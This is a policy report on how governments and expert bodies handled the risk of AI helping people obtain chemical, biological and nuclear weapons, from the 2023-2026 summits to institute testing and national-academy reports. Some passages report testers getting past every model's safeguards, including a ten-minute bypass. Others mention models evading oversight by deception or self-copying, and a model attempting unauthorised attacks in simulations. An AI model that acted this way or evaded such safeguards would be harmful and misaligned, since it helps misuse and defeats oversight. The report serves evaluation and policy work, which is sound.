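| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Chemical and biological | To work on thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit | 27 countries and the EU; China took part but did not sign |
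| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | None | To publish safety frameworks with thresholds, and to hold back models that cannot be kept within them | 16 companies at first; others joined later |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | None | To widen access to AI and make it more sustainable | About 60 countries, including China; the United States and Britain refused |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | None | To spread AI's benefits through voluntary cooperation | Nearly 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States, Britain and China |

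None of these texts names nuclear weapons as something AI might help a person obtain.

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) expresses special concern about "cybersecurity and biotechnology" and warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. It does not name CBRN weapons, although Biden had done so in his order two days before the summit opened. The 28 governments, which included the United States and China, probably found a general reference to biotechnology easier to accept, though the text gives no reason for the choice.

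The Bletchley declaration was broader than the British papers in one respect. The discussion paper had excluded specialised AI systems from its main subject, but the declaration included "relevant specific narrow AI" if it was as capable as the most advanced models and could cause harm. That wording could cover a biological AI model. The ministers in Seoul were the first to name biological weapons in a summit text, but they wrote only about "frontier AI models or systems" and so paid less attention to the specialised models that might help design such weapons.

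### The weapons threshold in Seoul

In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers at the AI Seoul Summit recognised that a model could pose a severe risk if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or the means of delivering them. They also listed as a severe risk that a model might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

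Much of the wording about weapons resembles older arms-control law. The ministers cited the chemical and biological weapons treaties and United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, which obliges states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state actors. The resolution also covers nuclear weapons, but the ministers omitted them from their own description.

They proposed to judge a model's abilities "without appropriate mitigations". A model could therefore count as dangerous even if it had been trained to refuse harmful requests, as under Biden's order. This makes sense for a threshold meant to show when safeguards are needed, because an evaluator who tested a model only with its safeguards in place might wrongly conclude that it was harmless without them.

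The ministers' wording leaves unclear what "meaningfully" covers. A chatbot might save a trained chemist a week of reading but leave a novice as helpless as before, and the wording does not settle whether that would count. It also does not settle whether the ministers were concerned with marginal risk or with any help at all. They had described a kind of danger without saying what level of it would be unacceptable, but they planned to work on thresholds with companies, researchers and civil society, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit.

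The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* went further than the ministers' own text, saying that countries had agreed for the first time to develop "shared risk thresholds". The ministers' text does not call the thresholds shared, and it states an ambition to develop proposals, which is much weaker than an agreement to adopt common limits. China's representatives joined the discussions in person, but China did not sign. Neither did Brazil or Ireland, which had both supported the Bletchley text. Mexico and New Zealand signed in Seoul, though neither was among the original Bletchley countries.

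Sixteen companies had made their own promises the day before. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Samsung and China's Zhipu.ai, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. Each promised to publish a framework explaining how it measured the risks of its frontier models and at what point a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable". If a company could not keep a model's risks below that point, it would "not develop or deploy" the model, the UK government said when announcing the agreement.

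The Seoul commitments went further than the White House commitments of July 2023, which included tests but no promise to stop if the results were bad. The companies now accepted in principle that a bad enough result should prevent a release. But each company would set its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", and did not have to use the ministers' description of weapons risk. Two companies could therefore set different limits and both comply.

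Seoul was the high point for this subject because the governments' and companies' promises complemented each other. Governments had identified a specific danger, companies had accepted that some risks should stop a release, and both had set the next summit as their deadline. Governments had also begun to build the means of checking. In a separate agreement, ten countries and the EU supported a network of AI safety institutes, according to the law firm Freshfields. The legal connection was still weak, because the leaders only "note" the companies' commitments in their declaration, published by the Prime Minister of Canada. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the company pledges but told Tech Monitor that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

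### The turn to investment and access

France held the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. President Emmanuel Macron announced there €109 billion of planned investment in AI in France, most of it private. The final text, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, dealt mainly with access, open markets, jobs and energy use. It praised the earlier summits and noted their commitments, but contained none of the thresholds that ministers had hoped to discuss.

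The United States and Britain both refused to sign the statement, for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Britain had put weapons risk on the summits' agenda, and its government, led since July 2024 by Keir Starmer, objected that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

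There was a serious case for the change of subject. Few countries have a company that can build a frontier model, so most governments had little to contribute to a discussion of when such a company should stop. They had a much more direct interest in whether their hospitals, schools and firms could use AI at all. The ministers in Seoul had already given innovation and inclusivity equal weight with safety, and had written that AI's benefits should be "shared equitably". Even the British intelligence-based paper of 2023 had warned that "disproportionate public anxiety" might lead people to reject useful technology. A large diplomatic meeting was also a doubtful place to define a weapons threshold, since the work requires specialists and some of the information is secret.

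These arguments justify adding subjects to the agenda, but they don't explain why the governments abandoned a task they had set themselves nine months earlier. Dario Amodei called the Paris summit a missed opportunity and wanted future meetings to focus more on security risks, including the misuse of AI by people seeking CBRN weapons. He had a commercial interest in how governments regulated his company, but he was also asking them to continue work they had promised.

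The companies did more than the governments to meet the Paris deadline. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had all published frameworks by the time of the summit, although some other signatories had not. A few days before it, the UK government added more organisations to the list in its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). But governments had not agreed on a threshold, so they had no common standard for judging whether a company had set its limits in the right place.

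India continued in the same direction when it hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Its organisers concentrated on access to computing power, skills, science and economic growth. Leading developers made new voluntary promises to share findings about how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. The New Delhi declaration won the widest support of any of the four summits, but committed its signatories to little. It treats security in general terms and names no class of weapon. The United States signed it, though its delegation rejected the idea of global governance of AI.

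### How the expert report changed its wording

The experts whom governments had commissioned were writing more about weapons, even as governments wrote less. In his October speech, Sunak had proposed an international panel inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments. Countries at Bletchley agreed to a report on the state of the science, chaired by Bengio. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and 30 countries had representatives on its advisory panel. The report reviewed existing research and included no new experiments, so its conclusions depended on what companies, institutes and academics had published.

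The interim edition appeared shortly before the Seoul summit in May 2024. It acknowledged experts' concern that general-purpose AI might help people develop biological weapons, but found no strong evidence that existing systems posed this risk. The few available studies had not clearly shown that a chatbot helped an attacker more than the internet did. The British discussion paper had taken a similar position seven months earlier. The ministers in Seoul were therefore describing a possible future danger.

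The International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, was more specific than the experts' earlier assessment. It said that recent systems had shown some ability to give instructions and solve problems relevant to known biological and chemical weapons. In some tests, a model had written better plans than human experts with internet access, and one company had raised its rating of its best model's biological risk from low to medium. The new evidence again concerned the quality of advice rather than laboratory results. The report added that a real attempt would still require substantial resources and skill, and that secrecy around the research made the overall risk hard to assess.

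The February 2026 edition went further, reporting that AI systems could now supply expert-level laboratory instructions. During 2025, several developers had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* lists biological weapons, deepfakes and cyberattacks among the growing concerns identified in the report.

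Both the evidence and the question had changed. In 2024 the experts looked for strong evidence of danger and found none. By 2026 they reported that companies had acted because they lacked strong evidence of safety. The experts still found it difficult to judge how much the need for materials, equipment and practical skill was holding attackers back.

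## How chemical and biological testing became central to government AI institutes

Sunak's complaint that AI companies were "marking their own homework" had appeared seven weeks earlier in a report by the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), a small team in his science department. The taskforce wanted a neutral body to test the most advanced models. It warned, for example, that a model that wrote better software could increase cyber threats, and that one that became "more capable at modelling biology" could increase biological threats. In November 2023 the team became Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI), and the United States announced a counterpart the same week.

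### From a taskforce to an institute

The British government had announced the team as the AI Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, with £100 million in funding, according to Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members*. When its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, arrived in June, the department employed one frontier AI researcher, who had paused his doctorate to take the job. Several large AI companies promised the taskforce early access to their models that month.

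Hogarth's first prominent recruits came from machine learning, so the taskforce looked elsewhere for biological expertise. In September it said it would work with RAND's Jeff Alstott, who testified to the Senate that month. By the end of October the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) also listed Gryphon Scientific, which had tested Claude for Anthropic, as a partner. Britain could therefore draw on some of the people behind the American warnings of 2023 when it designed its tests. The taskforce's advisory board included the head of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and two senior national security advisers.

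The institute's founding paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), listed four likely areas for early testing. The first, "dual-use capabilities", grouped chemistry and biology with cybercrime, persuasion, disinformation and the acquisition of weapons. Three months later, according to Hogarth's *AI Safety Institute* (2024), the institute had narrowed its work on misuse to two subjects: chemical and biological capabilities, and offensive cyber capabilities.

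Chemical and biological testing became central partly for practical reasons. UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) said that the institute had started with risks that were "both significant and plausible" and where it had in-house expertise or suitable partners. In biology, it had Gryphon and RAND. DSIT had also supported Sunak's case for government testing by arguing that the work required very sensitive knowledge. This argument applied more strongly to weapons than to bias or misinformation, which universities could study without a security clearance.

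UK AISI had 23 technical researchers in February 2024 and reported more than 30 by May. The £100 million funded all of the taskforce's work, so it reflects Britain's interest in AI safety generally rather than its spending on weapons risks.

The US AI Safety Institute began with far fewer resources. The Biden administration announced it on 1 November 2023 and put it inside NIST, the standards agency, which had little to do with weapons. Congress gave it up to $10 million for 2024. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, had sat on the British taskforce's advisory board and was best known for research on keeping AI systems under human control. The institute focused on biology mainly because of Biden's instructions to NIST in his executive order. It signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and borrowed specialists from other agencies.

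### How a test proceeds

AISI cannot test every model, so it chooses which to test based on how likely a model is to have harmful abilities and how many people will be able to use it. It estimates the likelihood from clues such as training compute. Not every chosen model goes through all the stages below, which together lead from a company's model to a public finding.

| Stage | What happens | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
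|---|---|---|---|
| Access agreement | A developer lets the institute use a model, often before release | How the version supplied behaves | How a later version will behave |
| Expert-written questions | Staff put questions to the model and mark its answers | Whether it has specialist knowledge, and whether newer models have more | Whether a person could put the answers to use |
| Automated agent tasks | The model gets software tools and a job with several steps | Whether it can complete digital work with little guidance | Whether the physical work would succeed |
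| Human studies | Some participants use the model and others only the internet | Uplift on the task chosen | Uplift on a real weapon |
| Expert baseline | Specialists attempt the same questions | How the model's score compares with theirs | Whether the model can replace an expert |
| Confidential report | The institute tells the developer what it found | That the developer knew | That the developer fixed the problem |
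| Public summary | The institute publishes selected results | The broad trend | Whether the withheld details support it |

The questions are harder to write than they may appear. Some are written from the point of view of a novice and contain misconceptions that the model must identify to answer correctly. Others are written from the point of view of a specialist who wants to work faster. For an agent task, the testers' software describes the job and the available tools to the model, which proposes an action. The software carries out the action and returns the result, and this repeats until the model finishes or runs out of steps.

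The human studies come closest to measuring uplift because they include a comparison group, which the MIT classroom exercise lacked. But they are slow, and completing a harmless stand-in task does not show that a participant could obtain a dangerous pathogen, produce it in quantity or spread it.

### The results of 2024

AISI's first results came from models that companies have long since replaced. Its researchers put 101 microbiology questions to a series of models released between 2021 and 2023, and accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to 60 per cent. They also found that chatbots and web search often gave users about the same information. A chatbot's coaching might sometimes help more than a search engine, but chatbots were wrong so often that they might also leave a novice worse off. AISI had prepared this material for the Bletchley summit, and acknowledged that it was meant to show policymakers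 the state of the field and not "to present robust evaluations research".

UK AISI's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024), published the day before the Seoul summit opened, was a more careful study of five models already on the market. The institute wrote more than 600 private questions on chemistry and biology and gave them to both the models and specialists, who could search the web and spend up to an hour on each. Most of the models did about as well as the specialists, but the human baseline rested on few people, with only two or three experts answering each question in most subject areas. The models also sometimes invented details when asked for code to control laboratory robots.

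When the same study tested safeguards with simple attacks, every model tested for this answered almost every harmful question at least once in five attempts. The attacks did not noticeably reduce accuracy on related harmless subjects. The institute concealed the models' identities by naming them after colours such as Red and Purple. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that outsiders could not tell which products they were or whether the institute had used the latest versions. Readers could learn that leading chatbots in general had weak safeguards, but they could not hold any company responsible.

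The British and American institutes first jointly tested a model before its release when they evaluated Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they identified by name. The American institute tested its biology skills with part of LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical research. Without extra tools, Claude scored well below human experts in every category tested except reading tables from scientific papers. With bioinformatics software, it did better than the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences, according to the institutes' technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

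Claude therefore did worse against experts in November than most of the anonymous models had done in May, probably because the questions were different. The British questions tested knowledge and skills relevant to security, while LAB-Bench tests the ability to interpret figures, tables and sequences, as a working biologist must. A model can reach "expert level" on one test without reaching it on another, because the term describes a result on a particular test.

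*Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, from the Center for AI Policy, a group that campaigned for AI regulation, said the results raised "alarming questions" about AI safety. That was a reasonable reading of the safeguard results, since both institutes could routinely get around the version of the safeguards they tested. The biology results gave less cause for alarm, because they showed that one model with the right software was good at one kind of question. The institutes had also warned readers not to treat their report as a judgement on whether any system was safe to release.

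In December the institutes published a second joint test, this time of OpenAI's o1. Specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* found that o1 was generally comparable with the best earlier models and again did better when it had bioinformatics tools. The version supplied had trouble using tools, so the institutes adapted their software to help it recover from errors. They noted that a better-prepared version might score higher.

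The biology findings in both reports came only from US AISI. UK AISI had run its own tests but was "not publishing its findings in this domain at this time", according to the two institutes' *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The published results came from a public question set that some models might have been trained on, a weakness that the private British tests avoid.

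### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, combined two years of tests on more than 30 systems. Experts averaged 38 per cent on open-ended biology questions, which the institute had made difficult, while the best models now scored up to 60 per cent higher, or about 61 per cent. On troubleshooting questions about what had gone wrong in a biology experiment, experts scored 44 per cent and the best models almost 90 per cent higher, or roughly 83 per cent.

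Low expert scores are common in this field. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* describes another virology test on which experts averaged 22.1 per cent in their own specialities, even with internet access. A model that beats them knows difficult details unusually well, but it could not necessarily run their laboratories, where a scientist with a failed experiment can inspect the equipment, ask a colleague and try again.

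The report's strongest evidence came from a study with human participants. Non-experts who used frontier models to write instructions for a virology procedure had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan than a group with only the internet had. The confidence interval ran from 2.8 to 7.9, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The corresponding difference in success rates depends on how many people in the internet group succeeded. If 5 per cent had, the rate for the group using models would be about 20 per cent. If 20 per cent had, it would be about 54 per cent.

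AISI's trial answered the main objection to the 2023 demonstrations, at least for written work. Gryphon and RAND's early comparison had found no significant scientific advantage from a chatbot, whereas AISI found a large one. AISI also had a selection of the model-written plans carried out in a laboratory, which confirmed that they could work. But the trial measured whether novices could produce a feasible plan, not whether they could carry it out.

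The evidence on whether chatbots help people carry out a plan was less clear. AISI reported that, in internal studies, novices with a chatbot could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. But more capable or determined people may have asked more questions, in which case the correlation would overstate how much the chatbot helped. The institute said it hoped to publish more of this work. Until it does, the reported results are some evidence that a lack of tacit knowledge is becoming less of an obstacle, but weaker evidence of how much less.

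Safeguards had improved most in biology. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert took ten minutes to find a general way around the first system's protections against biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. Getting around the second system's protections required a new method, which took more than seven hours to devise. AISI still got past the safeguards of every system it tested. It expected a novice to need much longer than its experts, and cautioned that an answer the model should have refused might be wrong or useless to a beginner.

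Chemical and biological weapons were still among UK AISI's main subjects in May 2026, according to News Times' *Inside the British Lab Hunting for Dangers Lurking in AI* (2026). The institute's most recent prominent results, however, have been about cyber. On 28 September 2026, for example, it announced that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier models.

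Some of the newest published biology results come from outside government. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for their developers, examined an OpenAI model that followed GPT-5.4. SecureBio judged that the model's strong reasoning and gaps in its refusals on dual-use subjects left a serious concern about planning by "expert actors". It had not systematically tested whether a determined user could get around the safeguards. The concern about experts matters because Biden's order and most of the early chatbot tests had focused on novices.

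### Classified tests for nuclear weapons

An institute inside a standards agency could write questions about microbiology, but questions about nuclear weapons presented a legal problem. American law treats information about the weapons' design as secret from the moment someone creates it, even outside government. So a company cannot lawfully assemble a realistic set of questions and answers, and its staff may not be able to tell whether a model's answer is right.

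Biden's national security memorandum of 24 October 2024 divided the testing of AI models between the US AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department. It made the institute the main point of contact for companies and required it to seek, within 180 days, voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. These tests would cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and harmful autonomous behaviour. The Energy Department, mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, would develop the ability to test models quickly for nuclear and radiological risks, using classified information where necessary.

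The memorandum also asked the institute, the Energy Department and Homeland Security to plan classified tests for chemical and biological risks from AI. On 20 November the institute launched a taskforce called TRAINS, short for Testing Risks of AI for National Security, to coordinate the agencies. It brought together the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health and ten national laboratories. TRAINS gave the institute, a small civilian office, access to expertise it could not have hired, but the taskforce had no authority over AI companies.

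The NNSA had already begun testing Claude for nuclear risks in April 2024, by agreement with Anthropic. The two organizations then built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmful and harmless. NNSA experts supplied a list of warning signs that Anthropic could use without receiving secret designs. Anthropic wrote several hundred artificial prompts for the trials, which meant it did not have to hand over users' conversations.

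In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier had caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and had wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. The result is encouraging, but it came from a small set of artificial examples. If 150 harmless prompts had produced no false alarms, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 2 per cent, which would mean many mistaken alerts on a service with millions of conversations. When Anthropic used the classifier on Claude, news of events in the Middle East set off some false alarms. The project was useful to policy as a method of cooperation, because it produced a working safeguard without the government sharing its secrets or the company sharing its customers' data, although nobody outside could check the underlying nuclear tests.

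The American institute, renamed CAISI, kept biosecurity and chemical weapons in its mandate. But its best-known report of 2025, on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, focused on cyber skills, software, security weaknesses and political censorship.

### Compulsory access in Europe

The European Union gave its testers legal powers that their counterparts in Britain and the United States did not have. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. From August 2026 the Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it, fine a developer that refuses, and restrict the model's sale if the risks are serious enough. A code of practice published in July 2025 to help companies comply with the Act lists CBRN weapons as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess.

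The EU's AI Office had legal powers but still needed virologists and chemists. In 2025 it invited bids for technical help worth about €9 million. One of the six lots covered CBRN risks, and its contractors would describe how an attack might happen and develop tests for the relevant abilities. Britain, which had begun with experts and voluntary cooperation from companies, could start testing within months. The EU may be better placed if a developer stops cooperating, because it began with a law.

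### Testers without a veto

AISI depends on developers for access to models before release. Nine companies agreed at Bletchley to work with governments on testing, but companies outside that group have no obligation to the institute, and participants can decide how much to share and when. The institute can examine open-weight models without permission once they are public, but by then nobody can withdraw them. There are also questions about its independence, because it hired senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind and, according to News Times, began with a Downing Street meeting between Sunak and the heads of three companies it would test. The institute describes itself as "an independent evaluator" and presents its work as a second check on companies that remain responsible for their own products.

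Short test periods make low scores harder to interpret than high ones, because a low score may mean only that the testers ran out of time. In their joint reports of 2024, the institutes acknowledged that users would probably find better ways to draw out Claude's abilities and get around its safeguards than staff could in a limited time. The institutes planned longer tests after release, which help officials follow a trend but do not prevent a premature launch. Anthropic received the findings on Claude before releasing the model on 22 October 2024, but the public did not see them until 19 November.

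Neither institute could stop a release, and both said so. The British institute said in its founding paper that it would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for a company's decision. A good argument for this restraint is that the testing methods were too new to support a reliable pass mark, and government certification might have persuaded customers that an inadequately tested product was harmless. But a serious finding would change nothing unless the company chose to act on it. The Seoul promises also let companies set their own limits.

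AISI keeps its methods confidential partly because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do well or badly on them. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the most important tests, as with Anthropic's 2023 study. In May 2024 the institute said it was assembling an external panel to review future publications. Specialist reviewers with access to the questions could check the work without making the questions public, which is better than asking outsiders to trust the results.

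Funding was also a weakness. Britain promised to keep funding at the taskforce's 2024–25 level each year until 2030, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. This condition protects taxpayers but also gives the institute some reason to present its findings as urgent. The American institute relied on small annual sums from Congress and on an executive order that lasted 15 months.

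Some of the testing also depended on philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had helped pay for LAB-Bench, the question set used for the American biology results. In a later call for research proposals, it warned that capability evaluations were "not on track for the role they are expected to play". Open Philanthropy had a reason to stress the gap because it was about to fund more evaluations, but the institutes' own caveats support the same conclusion. When the Trends Report appeared, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described the report as data for decision makers and said it was not meant to recommend policy.

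## What commissions and national academies concluded

The testing institutes mostly reported what AI models could do and left policy advice to expert commissions, academies and think tanks. These groups sorted scattered claims into findings that officials could cite, and sometimes narrowed the claims. The subject was also gaining attention. In its summary of a 2026 workshop, the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, wrote that AI and biology had been a "new boutique issue" two years earlier and was now "center stage" (CGSR (2026)).

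Two private organisations published advice in 2023, before anyone had run a large controlled study of uplift. Helena, which brings leaders together to work on global problems, called for tests of AI models and stronger DNA screening. The Nuclear Threat Initiative proposed an international forum on AI and biology, and later set one up itself. Both went on to work with RAND. About 25 experts attended the Initiative's workshop, held alongside the 2025 Paris summit. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* reported that scientists and policymakers still lacked a full understanding of how capable frontier models were. Helena held two more practical workshops in 2026. According to RAND's *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats*, 15 specialists at the second worked out what resources and measures of success each proposed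 safeguard would need.

### The National Academies on biological AI models

The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, produced the most careful assessment of biological AI models. The Defense Department commissioned it, as Biden's executive order required, and asked how AI design tools and the biological data used to train them might increase or reduce the threat from agents that could cause an epidemic or pandemic. That question largely left out general chatbots, the subject of most of the alarm in 2023.

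The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) tried to isolate what AI added to existing biotechnology, a difference its committee called ∆AI. The committee looked for this difference at each stage of biological engineering, in which scientists design something, build it, test it and learn from the result. It found the largest gains in generating ideas and designs, and some in interpreting results. AI did not necessarily make the physical work of building and testing any easier. The committee wanted officials to judge the full risk by combining its findings with a framework the Academies had published in 2018, which also considers how usable something would be as a weapon, what an attacker would need, and how well defenders could respond.

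The committee then judged three possible misuses:

- **Designing toxins.** Existing tools could do this, but the harm would probably be local.
- **Making an existing pathogen more harmful.** Some tools might predict specific features related to severe disease. They had too little data, and the biology was too complex, for them to do much more.
- **Designing a virus from scratch.** No available tool could do it, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one.

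These findings narrowed the common claim that AI could help someone create a new pandemic. But the committee also reported that some AI-designed toxins might escape DNA screening, the safeguard that almost every expert body recommends.

The committee treated new datasets as an early warning of new AI abilities. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from about 200,000 structures in a standardised public database, and few other areas of biology have anything comparable. The committee therefore recommended that the Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute adopt an "if-then" strategy. If researchers assembled good data on how viruses spread, for example, officials would start checking for models that could exploit it.

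This approach would distinguish between kinds of biological data, whereas Biden's order applied a single compute threshold to all models trained mainly on biological sequences. Large biological datasets also take time and money to collect, so officials might have some warning before anyone builds a dangerous model. But they would have to know about the dataset, which is harder if a company or a foreign government owns it. The committee left it to the agencies to decide what level of ability should trigger action.

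The committee also wanted federal agencies to pay for large, well-organised biological datasets and make them public, partly because AI developers need them to design vaccines and treatments. It called for more research on infectious agents, better disease surveillance, and an emergency partnership with industry modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for COVID-19 vaccines. Some of the data useful for these purposes could also help someone design a pathogen. The committee acknowledged this conflict but suggested only that a "risk-benefit assessment may be useful".

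One committee member wrote in The Connected Ideas Project that the truth was "neither so dire nor so utopian" as the public debate suggested. The study came out at a bad time politically. Trump had revoked the order behind it two months earlier, and three months later the institute that was supposed to help run the if-then strategy became CAISI.

### The biotechnology commission and competition with China

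Congress created its own advisory commission, known as NSCEB, in the defence law for 2022, as the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025) explains. The commission had to review advances in biotechnology as a whole, so AI misuse was only one of its subjects. Senator Todd Young, the Indiana Republican who had helped organise Schumer's AI forums, chaired it.

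NSCEB's *Interim Report* (2023) set out three aims: preparing the government for an age of biology, speeding up innovation, and preventing misuse. In a joint reply published by the Center for Health Security (2024), biosecurity groups welcomed these aims as a good foundation.

In January 2024 the commission issued short papers on AI and biology. The paper on risk treated chatbots and biological design tools separately and said policymakers should consider the type of tool and the user's laboratory skill and intent (NSCEB (2024)). In another paper, commission staff proposed regular intelligence assessments of future risks as an idea under consideration, not an official recommendation (NSCEB (2024)). According to NSCEB's *2024 End of Year Update* (2024), several of the commission's policy ideas had become law with bipartisan support by the end of the year.

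NSCEB published its final report, *Charting the Future of Biotechnology*, in April 2025 after more than 1,800 consultations and a review of classified material. The introduction covers China's plans, American weakness, China closing the gap and the need to win "the Biotechnology Race". The commission warned that the United States would lose its lead within three years without urgent action. According to BioCentury, it summarised its strategy as "make America innovate faster, and slow China down". The first of its 49 recommendations was to create a National Biotechnology Coordination Office, and Young introduced a bill, S. 1387, to carry out some of the main ones.

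The report still covered misuse, but the commission now tied it to rivalry between states. In a passage that the think tank CSIS later quoted, the commission argued for early detection of biological threats to protect the country "against adversaries' misuse of biotechnology". It also urged work with other countries on standards to prevent accidents and deliberate harm. Misuse and rivalry are connected because the same data, laboratories and AI models can support a drug industry or a weapons programme, and because a country that leads in biotechnology has more influence over the rules. The connection probably also helped biosecurity survive the change of administration, since competition with China had strong Republican support.

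Slowing Chinese biotechnology would do nothing to stop an American from using a chatbot to help make a biological weapon, and it could make Beijing less willing to agree on common rules for DNA sellers. The commission finished its report before Trump took office, and BioCentury noted that his administration had since frozen billions of dollars in university research funding and driven out a quarter of the staff at the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines.

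### From single fixes to layers

In *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* (2025), CSIS expressed more alarm about chatbots than the Academies had about design tools. It relied heavily on the developers' own tests. It cited an Anthropic trial in which one employee using Claude scored 91 per cent on a planning task, above the 80 per cent that the company treated as a sign of greatly increased risk. CSIS also reported that the average score was below 80 per cent, which makes the 91 per cent much weaker evidence.

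CSIS also argued that biological weapons now took fewer resources to attempt. The American programme in the Second World War employed about 4,500 people, whereas the cult Aum Shinrikyo had fewer than two dozen technical members in the 1990s. But Aum's biological attacks failed, so the comparison is little evidence of how many people a successful attack requires. CSIS's recommendations were modest. It wanted Congress to protect CAISI and its parent agency from proposed budget cuts, CAISI to test biological models as well as chatbots, and the White House to develop better DNA screening.

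In January 2026, the Federation of American Scientists drew up a list of options from a round table it had held the previous June. The participants, who included congressional staff and commission officials, thought the most practical measures available were outside AI models, in DNA screening and other parts of the supply chain. They also wanted better detection of outbreaks, though BioWatch, an American system for detecting biological attacks on cities, had lost trust because it repeatedly raised false alarms over natural microbes.

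Two larger strategies appeared on 18 August 2026. Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, Biden's former homeland security adviser, led work on one of them, *Deterrence by Resilience*, at Harvard's Belfer Center. *Deterrence by Resilience* proposed that federal law require biological testing of advanced models before release and reports of incidents afterwards. It also called for compulsory DNA screening, nationwide disease monitoring, and better ways of tracing an engineered pathogen to its maker. These measures were meant to convince potential attackers that they would probably fail or be caught. Like the commission, the team worried about dependence on Chinese drug supplies, but it also wanted a formal dialogue with China on reducing biological risks, similar to earlier talks on nuclear terrorism.

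RAND (2026) proposed nine measures. Three limit access to dangerous information and AI tools, one extends screening of biological materials, two detect misuse, and three deter attacks through early warning, attribution and a fast response. RAND designed them for different attackers. Denying materials or information might stop a lone amateur, but a state programme could work around these barriers and might be deterred only by a higher chance of failure or exposure. RAND also wanted companies and governments to pool warning signs, because someone who tries several chatbots and several DNA sellers may look harmless to each one. A shared system would also collect information about many legitimate scientists.

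The table's last column shows where later government action overlaps with a report's advice. This overlap does not prove that the report caused the action.

| Report | Sponsor or publisher | Question | Judgement of present risk | Main recommendation | Taken up by a government? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helena and Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2023 | The two organisations | How to manage AI's effect on biosecurity | Growing but poorly measured | Safeguards on models and DNA orders; an international forum | Partly: Biden's order covered testing and DNA screening |
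| National Academies, March 2025 | Defense Department | What biological AI models add to the threat | Toxins possible; no new epidemic virus | Monitor data and abilities together | Partly: the July 2025 AI Action Plan sought biological testing of models |
| NSCEB, April 2025 | Congress | How to lead in biotechnology and secure it | The US may soon lose its lead to China | A national coordination office | Bill introduced; some earlier ideas became law in 2024 |
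| CSIS, 2025 | CSIS | How AI might assist bioterrorism | Chatbots close to helping novices | Fund CAISI, test biological models, improve screening | Partly: new DNA policy in November 2026 |
| Federation of American Scientists, January 2026 | Future of Life Institute | What experts can agree on | Real but hard to quantify | Faster testing and layered defences | Partly: the same DNA policy |
| Belfer Center, August 2026 | Harvard | How to deter biological attacks | Capabilities spreading beyond states | Federal rules for models, plus resilience | Screening only, for recipients of federal life-sciences funding |
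| RAND, August 2026 | RAND | How to prevent an AI-enabled pandemic | Most dangerous thresholds not yet crossed | Nine layered measures | Screening only, for recipients of federal life-sciences funding |

The reports are less independent of one another than they appear in the table, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected bodies would be. The Academies reproduced the commission's papers as *2024 Workshop Background Reading* (2024) for a meeting on biotechnology, and CSIS and the Federation of American Scientists both cited the commission. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues thanked RAND's Jason Matheny and the former White House adviser Ben Buchanan for their help.

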